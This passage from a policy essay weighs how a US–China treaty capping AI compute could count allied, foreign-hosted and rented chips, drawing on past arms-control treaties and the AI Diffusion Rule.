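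Counting allied compute on an ordinary day would overstate what the United States is using and might still miss a loan of compute made the following week. This is a reason to count loans when they happen, though a short loan may end before the treaty body hears of it.

### Five options in numbers

Suppose the United States has 15 million H100e under a cap of 18 million, and China has 2.5 million under a cap of 3 million. America's allies own 1.5 million, and China's partners own none. The table shows how much the United States and China could each add, in millions of H100e.

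| Option | United States | China | US allies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave allies out, with a non-circumvention clause | 3.0 | 0.5 | No limit |
| Count allies in full | 1.5, shared with allies | 0.5 | Share of the 1.5 |
| Compensate China, keeping the ratio | 3.0 | 0.75 | No limit |
| Compensate China, keeping the difference | 3.0 | 2.0 | No limit |
| Give allies their own caps, 2 million in all | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
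| Set one ceiling of 20 million for the bloc | 3.5, shared with allies | 0.5 | Share of the 3.5 |

Counting allies in full restrains the American side most, but it lets allies use up an allowance that Washington negotiated for itself. South Korea's plans alone come to about 600,000 H100e, or 40% of the 1.5 million left. Washington would have a strong reason to delay those chips, and it could use export controls to do so.

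Compensation depends heavily on what it is supposed to preserve. The two caps have a ratio of six to one. To keep that ratio after adding the allies' 1.5 million to the American side, China's cap would rise to 3.25 million:

(18 + 1.5) ÷ 6 = 3.25.

To keep the original difference of 15 million, it would have to rise to 4.5 million. The Soviet demand corresponds to this larger increase, because Moscow wanted a missile of its own for each British or French one. Under nuclear parity, keeping the ratio at one to one was the same as keeping the difference at zero. Either kind of compensation would also let total compute grow, which defeats part of the purpose of a cap.

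Separate caps for allies would fit international law best, because each ally would consent to its own limit and inspections, but they would take the longest to negotiate. A bloc ceiling is more flexible because an ally could pass spare allowance to the United States, but Chinese negotiators would notice that the United States could then exceed 18 million.

Leaving allies out is the quickest option, but it depends entirely on a non-circumvention clause, which bars each side from using allies to evade its cap. SALT II's clause was so general that Washington and Moscow interpreted it differently. A compute treaty could list the forbidden acts, such as emergency loans of compute above a set size or paying for an ally's cluster in return for priority access to it.

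### HMAS Australia

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 counted associated countries' forces in full. The text in the UK Treaty Series, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), gives the British Empire a single total of 525,000 tons for replacement battleships and battle cruisers, the same as the United States, and sets no separate totals for self-governing Dominions such as Canada and Australia.

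Australia had one such ship, the battle cruiser HMAS *Australia*. The treaty lists it among 20 named ships for the Empire to scrap, without mentioning its owner. At about 17,000 tonnes, it made up 3% of the Empire's total.

The ship mattered to Australians for more than her tonnage. She had led the country's new fleet into Sydney in 1913, and a *Sydney Morning Herald* editorial, reproduced by the Naval Historical Society of Australia, credited her with having "helped us largely to our nationhood". On April 12, 1924, the navy towed her out to sea and sank her. The treaty was only one cause of her end. She was expensive to run, and the navy had already put her into reserve in December 1921, two months before the signing, according to the Royal Australian Navy's *HMAS Australia (I)*.

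The British Empire was well suited to a single total under the Washington Naval Treaty. Australia had consented, since its minister for home and territories, George Pearce, signed the treaty on its behalf. The battlecruiser HMAS Australia had also spent most of the First World War with the British fleet in the North Sea, which suggests that Britain could rely on it. The United States has no comparable claim on Japanese or South Korean compute today. If it counted allied compute toward its own cap anyway, it might one day ask South Korea to switch off old chips so that a lab in Texas could install new ones.

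Two other articles of the treaty would be good models for a non-circumvention clause. Article XVIII forbade the parties to give or sell a warship to a foreign navy. Article XVII forbade a party at war to take over a warship it was building for another country, as Britain had done in 1914 with two battleships meant for the Ottoman Empire. A compute treaty could forbid a party to take over foreign customers' capacity in a crisis, although nobody could inspect a data center fast enough to stop it.

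### Ceilings for a bloc that dissolved

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set weapons ceilings for each alliance. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could each have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The members of each alliance then divided its ceilings among themselves.

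The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (UK Treaty Series, 1993) defined one bloc as the states that had signed the Warsaw Pact in 1955 and the other as those that had joined the Western alliance treaties of 1948 and 1949. Because the definition depended on past signatures, a country that changed sides stayed in its old group.

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, more than a year before the treaty fully entered into force. The Soviet Union broke up that December, and its successor states divided its allowance at Tashkent the following May, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. Hungary, Poland and other former Pact members later joined NATO and kept the allowances they received as part of the Eastern bloc.

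*The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, by the Arms Control Association, reports that by 2007 the 22 NATO members in the treaty were entitled to a combined 101,697 weapons, 29% more than NATO's original ceiling. They had only 61,281, so the imbalance was mostly in entitlements rather than actual weapons. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had joined NATO without joining the treaty and had no limits at all, which Russia resented. A 1999 revision that would have replaced the bloc ceilings never entered into force. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left in 2023.

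The treaty's bloc ceilings worked well for cutting two existing arsenals, and its members destroyed or converted more than 52,000 weapons. The ceilings worked badly once countries changed sides, so a compute treaty would need a procedure for moving a country's allowance when its alliances change. It would also need to divide the ceiling differently, because the 1990 treaty let no country have more than about a third of the permitted weapons, while in the example above the United States owns 91% of its bloc's compute.

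### Bargaining with a stronger or weaker rival

Chinese officials have long resisted limits that would preserve an American lead. In July 2020, when the United States wanted China to join its nuclear talks with Russia, Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said China would join the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. He added that he did not expect this to happen. China's official position is that the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts first.

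McGuire makes the American argument for negotiating from strength in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He worked on US–China AI policy under President Biden and on arms control with Russia before that. He reports that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they blame Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. He concludes that Beijing will not accept real limits on AI while it thinks it can catch up. He proposes tightening export controls until the American lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24, because he thinks China would then value even modest limits on the United States.

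McGuire's account of Chinese thinking is an American one, and it only partly fits Fu's statement. Fu objected to an unequal starting point, and China has joined agreements it considered even-handed, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. McGuire's plan also has a weakness on the American side, because the United States has less reason to limit itself the further ahead it is, and Congress would have to approve any treaty that did so.

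The naval treaty shows that a weaker party can accept a lower limit for a time if it gets something else in return. Japan took 315,000 tons against 525,000 each for the United States and the British Empire. In exchange, Article XIX stopped both of them from fortifying many of their Pacific islands, including Guam and Hong Kong. Japan came to resent the ratio. At the end of 1934 it gave notice that it would end the treaty, which lapsed two years later. A compute ratio of six to one would be much more unequal than five to three. The obvious equivalent of Article XIX would be looser chip export controls, which McGuire opposes.

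Allied compute matters more in this bargain when the American lead is small. In the example, adding the allies' 1.5 million H100e to the American total raises the US–Chinese ratio only from 6.0 to 6.6. Washington could probably concede the point without losing much, and Beijing would gain little from winning it. If the United States had 6 million H100e and China had 5 million, the same 1.5 million would more than double the American lead. The two countries would be wise to settle the question while the lead is still large enough that the answer matters little.

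### What allies would object to

No allied government has had to respond to a proposal to count its compute, so we have to infer their likely objections from their present policies. Many of those policies aim to reduce dependence on the United States. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, notes that even close allies have called for AI compute from non-American suppliers. These allies would be unlikely to welcome a treaty that counted their compute toward a US cap.

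The European Union plans up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each. If all five used GB300s, they would add 1.25 million H100e. Under full counting, that would take most of the 1.5 million that the United States and its allies have left in the example, and the US government would have to choose between its own companies and Europe's. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, construction had not begun on any of the gigafactories more than a year after the programme was announced.

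Allies could also argue that they might refuse to lend their compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or group with even a single-digit share of the world's compute could do real harm by taking it offline, much as oil producers can by cutting supply. An ally might value its clusters partly for the influence they give it in Washington. France and the UAE are planning a joint data center venture worth more than $30 billion, and neither has an obvious reason to want its compute counted as American.

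Some allies have more to gain from close ties with the United States. Egan proposes that Britain and Australia become trusted partners in developing the most advanced AI, which would help the United States cope with its shortage of power and building sites. If American laboratories trained their best models in those countries to get around these limits, China would have a strong case for counting the clusters toward the US cap, and the British and Australian governments would find it hard to call them independent.

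Separate caps would respect allies' independence but could keep them in a weak position. Japan or South Korea might object to receiving a small fraction of the American allowance because its companies started late, and China has much the same complaint.

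## Rules that combine location, ownership and use

A rule with a single test assigns a cluster to a country by its location, its owner or its user alone. If that country has no cap, the chips count toward neither the American nor the Chinese total, even if they have other ties to the United States or China. INF Tech's racks in Indonesia would not count under the location or ownership rules. They would count under the use rule, but an American company's cluster abroad would not if local firms rented it.

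Applying several tests closes such gaps, but the tests can assign the same chip to different countries. A chip with an American owner and a Chinese tenant is American by ownership and Chinese by use. If both tests apply, the chip counts toward both countries' caps.

No published proposal for a national cap specifies how to combine the location, ownership and use tests. The table applies three inferred rules to the example cluster of 100,000 H100e.

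| Combined rule | Counts against the US | Counts against China | Allowance used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any tie to a capped state | 100,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Tenants first, then the owner | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Separate ceiling on hosting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate ceiling on owning | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Separate ceiling on renting | 30,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 |

### Any tie counts

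Under the broadest rule, a chip counts against a state that hosts it and against the home state of any company that controls or rents it, but only once per state. The American company controls all 100,000 H100e, so all of them count against the United States. The American laboratory's 30,000 add nothing because they are already in that total. The Chinese firm's 50,000 also count against China. In general:

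allowance used = chips tied to either state + chips tied to both = 100,000 + 50,000.

Neither government gains room under this rule. The American total, at home and abroad, would be at least 16.1 million H100e, which leaves at most 1.9 million under the hypothetical cap of 18 million. China's total would be about 2.8 million against a cap of 3 million. The rule would also change who rents from whom, because an American laboratory adds to the US total when it rents from an Indonesian provider but not when it rents from an American one. The US government would therefore want American-owned clusters to serve American laboratories first, and Chinese tenants would tend to rent from providers from countries without caps.

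Investigators need ownership and rental records to apply the rule, but they can often stop once they prove one tie to a country. For example, the chips that Speedmatrix ran for Alibaba would count toward China's cap no matter who really owned Megaspeed. The treaty would still have to define what qualifies as a tie, since a pension fund's 1% stake should not make a whole cluster count toward the cap of the fund's home state.

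Evasion is difficult because a party has to end every tie to a cluster, whether through location, ownership or use. If the American company sold the example cluster to local investors, the US total would fall only to the 30,000 that the laboratory rents. If American firms then rented the whole cluster back, the total would return to 100,000.

### Tenants first, then the owner

The treaty can avoid double counting by applying the tests in order. Compute rented long-term by a tenant from a capped state counts toward that state's cap, and the rest counts toward the cap of the controlling owner's home state. China's count is then 50,000 H100e. The US count is the other 50,000, of which the American laboratory rents 30,000 and local firms rent 20,000. The local firms' compute counts toward the US cap because their country has no cap and the owner is American.

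Compared with ownership by control, the United States gains 50,000 H100e of room under its cap and China loses the same amount. The American total would be at least 14.6 million H100e, the estimate for the use rule, because it would also include chips that American firms rent from foreign owners.

This ranking would spare inspectors a lot of work, because they would need contracts only for large tenants from the two capped states. Thousands of small local customers could stay anonymous. The ranking would also give the US government a reason to look for hidden Chinese tenants in American clusters. If the Chinese firm rented through a local reseller and nobody noticed, its 50,000 H100e would count toward the US cap.

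That incentive disappears when the owner comes from a country without a cap. If a Malaysian company owned the cluster, the Chinese firm could conceal its use through the same reseller without adding to the US total. The 20,000 H100e that local firms rent would also count toward neither cap. As a last resort, the treaty could count compute against the host state, so that a British-owned cluster in Virginia with only British customers would count against the United States. This would not bring clusters in Malaysia under a cap unless Malaysia also had one.

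### Separate ceilings for hosting, owning and renting

The treaty could instead keep separate accounts of location, ownership and use for each state and never add them together. A chip could then appear in several accounts without counting twice against any allowance. The United States would record 100,000 H100e of the example cluster as owned and 30,000 as rented, while China would record 50,000 as rented.

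Each government could then limit what worries it most. China could seek a low ceiling on American ownership, and the United States could seek one on Chinese rentals. China might accept a tight rental ceiling in return for a higher ceiling on compute at home, since a foreign provider can cut off rented compute in a crisis. But negotiators would have to agree on six numbers instead of two.

Selling a cluster to a friendly buyer and renting it back would move its chips from the ownership account to the rental account. What limits access is therefore the sum of two ceilings, because every chip that a state's companies can use is one they either own or rent:

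usable compute ≤ ownership ceiling + rental ceiling.

With ceilings of 2 million and 1 million, Chinese companies could use at most 3 million H100e, the same as under the single cap.

The three accounts together need more data than either of the other rules, but an error in one need not affect the others. Even if nobody knew how much compute Chinese firms were renting, inspectors could still check whether the chips inside China exceeded the separate cap on them.

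### Two ceilings for every tank

Negotiators wrote separate ceilings for ownership and location into a 1999 revision of the conventional forces treaty. The treaty's 30 members signed the revision on November 19, 1999, at an Istanbul summit of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The revision was meant to replace the bloc ceilings, which the White House (1999) called obsolete.

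The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) gave every member a national ceiling on its own tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Members with territory in the treaty area also received a territorial ceiling on only the three kinds of ground weapon, which included the state's own weapons and any foreign ones it allowed on its soil. An American tank in Germany therefore counted against both the American national ceiling and the German territorial one. This double counting did no harm because the national ceiling limited how many weapons a country could own, while the territorial ceiling limited how many could be stationed in one place.

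Foreign weapons also needed the host's explicit consent in advance, unless international law or a UN Security Council resolution allowed them. Clinton (1999) said in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* the stronger consent rule mattered to Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia and Azerbaijan.

Applied to compute, the model would count the example cluster toward the United States' limit as owner and toward the host state's territorial ceiling. That would stop American companies from building without limit in the Gulf, provided that the Gulf states joined and accepted ceilings. It would not limit the 50,000 H100e that the Chinese firm rents, because the 1999 text was written for tanks and other weapons that are not rented by the hour, and it has no rule for counting equipment toward a renter's limit.

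The revision could enter into force only if all 30 members ratified it. At the same summit Russia had promised to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova, and NATO members refused to ratify until it did. Russia ratified in 2004 and denied that the promises had any legal link to the treaty. It later closed bases in Georgia but kept soldiers in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova. Russia also relied on promises outside the treaty, listing other members' refusal to honour commitments from 1998 and 1999 among the "exceptional circumstances" that concerned it in a declaration recorded by the Dutch Treaty Database.

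The design failed for political reasons before anyone could test the arithmetic. Every member had to ratify it, so each had a veto, and the dispute was over foreign forces on a host's soil, the issue that territorial ceilings were meant to settle. A compute treaty could take effect once the United States and China had ratified it, with each host's territorial ceiling starting when that host joined.

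### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses a broad test much like the any-tie rule. Each member must destroy the chemical weapons it "owns or possesses" and those "located in any place under its jurisdiction or control". The first phrase covers a state's weapons abroad, and the second covers weapons at home that belong to somebody else. A member must also report weapons on its territory that another state owns and holds in a place which that state controls.

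Two states can be responsible for the same shell, but this causes no accounting problem because the permitted number is zero and destroying the shell meets both states' obligations. Under a cap of several million H100e, the same wording would count one cluster toward two states' totals. The wording is therefore a better model for deciding who must declare a cluster than for deciding whose total includes it.

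The convention also divides the work of destroying weapons that one state has left in another. A state that abandoned chemical weapons abroad after January 1, 1925, without the host's consent, must destroy them and supply the money, experts and equipment. The host must cooperate. The main case is Japan, whose army left hundreds of thousands of chemical shells in China at the end of the Second World War. Japan pays for their destruction, and China gives access to the sites. The work missed its first deadline in 2007 and was still under way in the 2020s.

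States could divide duties for data centers in a similar way. The owner's home state could declare the chips, the tenant's home state could confirm the contract and the host state could admit inspectors, even though the chips would count toward only one state's cap. However, assigning duties clearly may not get the work done quickly, since Japan made slow progress despite its clear duty to pay.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

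The nearest thing to a combined rule for compute was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States issued on its own in January 2025. It sorted countries into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 partner countries could buy advanced chips almost freely for use in those countries. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained shut out. In all other countries, the rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), limited both the host country and the companies operating there.

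| Who the limit applied to | Limit |
|---|---|
| A middle-group country, for buyers without special status | 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100e |
| The same country after a security agreement with Washington | Up to about 100,000 H100e |
| One buyer's small orders in a year | About 1,700 H100e, outside the country's limit |
| An approved company in one middle-group country | 40,000 H100e in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
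| An approved US company, worldwide | At most 50% of its compute outside the US, 25% in the middle group and 7% in any one country there |

The last row covers companies with "universal" approval, which let them build in many countries under one authorisation. The Bureau of Industry and Security based these percentages on all the chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, so the rule counted chips by owner to limit where they could be located. The rule also restricted use, because approved companies needed permission to rent out compute for training the most advanced models to customers from outside the United States and its 18 partners.

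The rule avoided double counting by applying only one limit to each chip. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a company's chips counted against the host country's limit until the company was approved, and against the company's own limit after that. The total in a country could therefore exceed the country's limit. Ten approved companies with 320,000 H100e each could have put 3.2 million in one country in 2027, on top of the country's own 50,000.

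Nor did the percentages limit total compute. A company that added 100,000 H100e at home could add up to 100,000 abroad, subject to the limits on the middle group. They favoured large companies, since a company needed a worldwide stock of about 1.43 million H100e to own a cluster the size of the example in one middle-group country:

100,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1.43 million.

Under the 7% limit, CoreWeave, which had 0.85 million H100e at the end of 2025, could have placed only about 60,000 there. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably break the limit.

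Chip companies such as Nvidia opposed the rule, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported. Governments also had complaints. Poland and the Baltic states are NATO allies, yet the rule put them in the middle group with Yemen. Rhodium Group pointed out that this split the European Union's internal market, and argued that some of the ratios and caps defied market logic. CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most, because its data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 MW in 2023 to about 3.5 GW in 2027. It also warned that middle-group countries might build their own alternative to American AI technology rather than accept being permanently behind the leaders.

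CSIS also objected that the country limit would cover fewer and fewer chips as chips became more powerful. It calculated that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 B200s or 13,000 GB300s. The GB300 figure is consistent with a TPP score based on 4-bit operations; by the 8-bit measure used for H100e, the limit would allow about 20,000 GB300s. The permitted computing power stays the same in every case, so the underlying objection is that the allowance falls behind the leading clusters as they grow, as any fixed cap would. This is a serious fault in an export policy meant to keep customers loyal, but it would be intended in a treaty meant to restrain growth.

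The treaty could address the complaint that the groups are unfair more easily than US rules could, because countries would consent to their limits, but it could not remove the advantage that percentages give companies with large stocks at home.

The Commerce Department abandoned the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, noted in a later decision that the text was still in the federal regulations because Commerce had not formally repealed it. Morrison Foerster notes that the remote-access rule of November 2026 formally removed most of the text but kept the worldwide reach of US controls on foreign-made chips and an exception for chips in manufacture. Companies never had to comply with the limits, so there is no record of how they would have evaded them.

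### When a rental becomes long-term

The tenants-first rule works only if the treaty defines a long-term tenant. The 1999 revision had a comparable problem with military exercises, which could push a host above its territorial ceiling for a while. If the excess lasted more than 42 days, it was classed as a "temporary deployment" with stricter reporting. Successive exercises counted together, so an army could not restart the 42-day count by renaming the next exercise.

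A treaty on compute should copy the clause on successive exercises but not the 42 days. In that time the Chinese tenant of the example cluster could perform roughly 140 times as many operations as the MIRI draft allows in one training run. A better threshold would multiply size by time. Suppose a tenant became long-term after using 1 million H100e-days in a year, across all its providers and subsidiaries. The Chinese firm would reach that in 20 days:

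1,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 20.

A start-up with 1,000 H100e would never reach the threshold. Once a tenant crossed it, the treaty would count the tenant's rentals from the first day, using the yearly average described for the use rule. The exact number is arbitrary, and a lower one would catch more tenants but require more paperwork.

The two governments would often check each other here. Washington would benefit from showing that a tenant in an American-owned cluster is long-term, and Beijing from showing the opposite, so each would have a reason to produce the contract that supports its case.

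### Moving chips and allowances

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required companies with universal approval to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries and 180 days' notice before sending any to a new data center. It would also have required every approved company to report its chips site by site each February and August. These periods suit hardware, which takes weeks to ship and install, but would be too long for rentals, which can start within minutes. A treaty could require advance notice of physical moves and sales, and a declaration of any large rental within a few days of signing.

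Servers may spend weeks in a Malaysian factory or warehouse on their way to Texas, and it would make little sense to count them toward Malaysia's total. The 1999 revision exempted ground weapons in transit from territorial ceilings if they stayed no more than 21 days in one country and 42 days in the treaty area. The American rule left chips in manufacture or storage out of country limits if exporters recorded what entered and left each facility.

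The rule stopped counting chips that companies had lost, damaged or resold, but it required verifiable disposal. Without proof of disposal, a company could report 10,000 chips as scrap and sell them to a smuggler.

States may also want to transfer allowance to one another. Under the 1999 revision, a member could raise its ceiling only if others lowered theirs by the same amount, and it had to give 90 days' notice. Lowering a ceiling did not by itself give another member the right to raise one. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia gave Kazakhstan, which had no entitlement, the right to hold 385 weapons.

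Such transfers need an absolute limit if allies have separate caps. The 1999 revision let a member raise its ceiling for a ground weapon by up to 20% in five years without every other member's consent, but by no more than 150 in the case of tanks. A 20% rule alone would let the United States add 3.6 million H100e to a cap of 18 million. America's allies would have only 2 million in total in the earlier example, so they could transfer all of it.

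### Existing contracts

Some rental contracts may run for up to seven years. If the treaty exempted every contract signed before it took effect, companies would rush to sign long ones during the talks, and much of the rented compute would stay outside the caps into the 2030s. Counting all of it from the first day could put a party over its limit and force providers to break contracts.

A gradual limit avoids both problems. Existing rentals would count from the start, but a party above its cap could reduce the excess over time. If China had 2.8 million H100e against a cap of 2.5 million, it might have three years to remove the extra 300,000, at 100,000 a year. The 1999 revision offers a model for supervision, since it allowed temporary excesses on a host's territory but required an update every two months until they ended. To deal with last-minute contracts, the rule would give no extra time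 to those signed after a cut-off date, which would fall before the talks became public.

The American rule had a much shorter grace period. Shipments already in transit on May 15, 2025 could proceed under the old terms if they arrived by June 16. That gave ships time to reach port, but a company would need far longer to replace a cluster that trains its main product.

### Who decides disputes

The two governments will disagree about facts, such as who controls a shell company in Singapore, and about what the treaty means. The conventional forces treaty sent both kinds of question to a Joint Consultative Group of its members. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits that group with resolving ambiguities and verification disputes. But the group decided by consensus, and the 1999 text let it "consider" disputes but not impose an answer. Under a consensus rule in a treaty between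 two rivals, either side could block any decision that raised its own compute total.

Hostile governments have accepted outside judges before. In 1981, after the hostage crisis, the United States and Iran set up a claims tribunal with three members chosen by each side and three neutral ones. It decided which companies were American or Iranian using an agreed test that combined place of incorporation with 50% ownership by the country's citizens. The tribunal settled thousands of claims, but many took years, and some cases between the two governments were still open decades later.

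A compute treaty could have a similar panel decide only who owned or rented a particular cluster on a particular date, and leave changes to the rules to the governments. The treaty would also need a default for the months or years before a ruling. Disputed chips could stay on the account where they last counted. Chips that had never counted anywhere could go on the account of the home state of the owner or tenant named by the challenger. That would encourage some false accusations, so a challenger that lost should have to take the same number of H100e onto its own account for as long as the dispute had lasted.
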